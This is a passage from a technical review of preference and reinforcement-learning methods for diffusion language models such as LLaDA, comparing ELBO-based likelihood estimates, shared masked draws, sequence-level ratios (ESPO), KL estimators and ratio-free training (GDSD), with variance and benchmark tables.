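| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Sharing draws reduced the variance of the estimated margin about a thousandfold. If the noise is normally distributed, a true margin of 2 would be estimated as negative 48 per cent of the time without shared draws and 9 per cent of the time with them. Yet the model trained without sharing scored only 0.8 points lower on GSM8K and scored highest on Arena-Hard.

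The damage was probably so small because noise in the margin affects only a pair's weight, which DPO keeps between 0 and 1. Sharing draws makes this weight more accurate but does not reduce the noise in the gradients of the policy's own bounds, since the reference policy has no gradient. Using more masked copies reduces both kinds of noise. This fits the results, in which a single copy did worse than four unshared copies on eight of the nine benchmarks. Importance weights have no upper limit, so sharing draws should matter more for them.

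The measured variances are rough. Going from one mask to four at a single noise level can reduce the variance by at most a factor of four, to 11.0, but the table gives 7.3. The estimates come from 128 preference pairs, so a few extreme pairs could have a large effect. The benchmark differences are also uncertain, since the 4.2-point gap between shared and unshared draws on HumanEval is only about seven of its 164 problems.

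The final model, LLaDA 1.5, was trained on 350,000 preference pairs. It scored higher than the original LLaDA on GSM8K (83.3, up from 78.6), the instruction-following test IFEval (66.2, up from 62.2) and HumanEval (52.4, up from 49.4). Its score barely changed on the harder mathematics test MATH and fell from 37.0 to 35.7 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Preference training with one masked copy reached 80.1 on GSM8K, so the extra copies account for about two thirds of the GSM8K gain. They made preference training use about eight times as much compute, though the total was still less than 0.5 per cent of the compute used for pre-training.

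### One ratio for the whole response

PPO and GRPO need the probability of each token given the tokens before it. A diffusion model may choose a token when later tokens are already visible or some earlier ones are still masked. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han et al., 2025) therefore argues that token ratios are ill-defined for diffusion models.

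Earlier methods used two substitutes. The *mean-field* approximation masks the whole response and predicts every token from the prompt alone, which ignores how tokens depend on one another. The other is a token's contribution to the ELBO. These contributions add up to a bound on the log-probability of the whole response, but each one averages over many contexts and is not the logarithm of any conditional probability.

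Their method, ESPO, treats the whole response as one action and uses the ratio

$$\rho = \exp\Big( \frac{\mathcal{B}_\theta(y \mid x) - \mathcal{B}_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{L} \Big).$$

Without the division by length, the ratios were too extreme for training. The division follows GSPO and has the same drawback, since a weight so close to one corrects very little. Dividing by length also nearly removes the bias from exponentiation. For a 256-token sequence, it reduces noise with a standard deviation of 5 nats to 0.02 nats, which inflates the average ratio by only 0.02 per cent.

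ESPO uses the same masked copies for both models and pairs each copy with its complement, which masks exactly the tokens that the first leaves visible, so every token contributes to the estimate. On Sudoku, both versions with the mean-field approximation failed to learn effectively. Training with token ratios based on the ELBO worked at first and then collapsed, while the sequence ratio gave fast and stable learning.

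Ou and colleagues also compared the three KL estimators as loss terms computed over whole responses. Only $k_2$ kept training stable. With $k_1$, whose average gradient is zero, the reward collapsed. With $k_3$, the reward stagnated, and the estimator's exponential caused rare but extreme spikes in the gradient.

Noise does affect $k_2$ as well, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta + \varepsilon)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v.$$

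With shared draws, $v$ measures how much the gap between the two models varies across masked copies. Minimising $k_2$ therefore also pulls the policy towards the reference on individual masked copies, which may help stability.

The next table gives accuracy averaged over three response lengths. The best competitor is whichever of two earlier methods, d1 and wd1, scored higher:

| Test | LLaDA | Best competitor | ESPO |
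|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 18.7% | 48.3% | 81.0% |
| Sudoku | 15.7% | 23.1% | 86.0% |
| GSM8K | 75.9% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| MATH | 37.0% | 37.7% | 39.5% |

Replacing $k_3$ with $k_2$ in d1 made little difference, so the choice of KL estimator does not explain the lead on Sudoku. The Sudoku gains may partly reflect the required answer format. Before training, Dream, another diffusion model, solved 8.5 per cent of puzzles when prompted for written reasoning and 98.1 per cent when prompted for a direct answer. ESPO raised the score with written reasoning to 71.8 per cent, so it may have taught Dream more about using the longer format than about solving Sudoku.

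Extra masked copies add proportionally less to training time in reinforcement learning than in DPO, because generating responses already takes much of the time. Going from one copy to four made ESPO's training 61 per cent slower. More copies sped up learning on Sudoku but helped little on Countdown, where rewards are sparse.

### Cheaper and tighter estimates

Fixed noise levels can replace random ones because the average log-probability changes smoothly with the share of masked tokens. *SLIM-RL* (2026) uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for estimating the area under a curve from a few points. With two points, at about 21 and 79 per cent masked, the rule is exact for any cubic curve. In the example with 200 tokens, it would give the correct average of −240 nats every time, apart from noise in the mask pattern. However, *SLIM-RL* calculates a separate sequence ratio at each noise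 level, and averaging ratios is not the same as exponentiating the average log-ratio. For example, log-ratios of +0.5 and −0.5 average zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1, but the two ratios average 1.13.

Other work reduces the computation needed for the estimate, or its variance. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) divides a response into blocks and calculates their contributions to the bound in a single pass per noise level, which makes reinforcement learning practical for longer texts. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a theorem that pruning the generation process lowers the variance of the ELBO estimate, but does not establish by how much.

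A lower bound is also poorly suited to penalising wrong answers, because lowering it does not guarantee that the probability falls. *SPG* (2025) therefore mixes the ELBO with an approximate upper bound when the advantage is negative. The ELBO is more stable with few samples but has a larger systematic bias, so the mixture trades bias against variance.

### Scoring the order that the model used

Even a noiseless ELBO describes a model that reveals tokens in random order, which is not how large diffusion models usually generate text. If a fixed rule picks which positions to reveal, such as those where the model is most confident, only one order can produce a given response. Turok and colleagues find this order by replaying generation. At each step they apply the rule, reveal the response's actual tokens at the chosen positions and add up their log-probabilities. The total is the response's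 exact log-probability under that rule.

For LLaDA on Wikipedia text, this lowered the measured perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) from 15.29 to 14.50. That is a difference of 0.053 nats per token, or about 11 nats over 200 tokens. Zhu and colleagues had described the gap between the ELBO and the exact log-probability as negligible, but they were comparing the ELBO with the log-probability under the random-order model. A gap that is equal for both models cancels in a log-ratio, but training could change the policy's gap by making its predictions more consistent across orders without making the response more likely.

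Exact scores also improved LLaDA's accuracy on all six multiple-choice tests, by up to 9.7 points, so they might make better implicit rewards. However, training with them takes much more computation, because a 256-token response revealed one token at a time needs 256 passes, and the gradient has to go through all of them, compared with eight masked copies in VRPO. A small update can also change which position the model is most confident about, which changes the order in which tokens are revealed and may make the log-probability jump.

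Reinforcement learning can instead use the probability of the path that generation took, meaning the positions and tokens chosen at every step. This gives an exact policy gradient without a sum over other orders, because the expected reward is an average over paths. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that an earlier method included token probabilities but left out position probabilities. Including the position probabilities adds a term to the gradient and greatly improved performance in the paper's experiments.

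### Training without a likelihood ratio

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, avoid estimating a ratio altogether. They start from the KL-penalised optimum, which multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential of its advantage. For a masked copy $y_t$, and without the optional pull towards a reference policy, this gives the target

$$\log p^*(y \mid y_t) = \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid y_t) + \psi A(y) - \log Z(y_t),$$

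where $\psi$ sets the size of the change. The policy learns to match this target by minimising a squared error. The constant $Z$ would require a sum over all possible responses, but it disappears when the software subtracts the average log-probability over the vocabulary at each position. Nothing in the loss exponentiates a noisy estimate.

Tang and colleagues report gains in test accuracy of up to 19.6 per cent over earlier ELBO-based methods when training Dream on planning tasks, and of 0.6 to 5 per cent with LLaDA. They argue that the method bypasses the mismatch between training and generation. It removes faulty importance weights but still trains the denoiser on randomly masked text, while generation by confidence produces a narrower set of partly masked responses. The denoiser can also only approximate the target, because it predicts hidden tokens independently and the advantage depends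 on the whole response.
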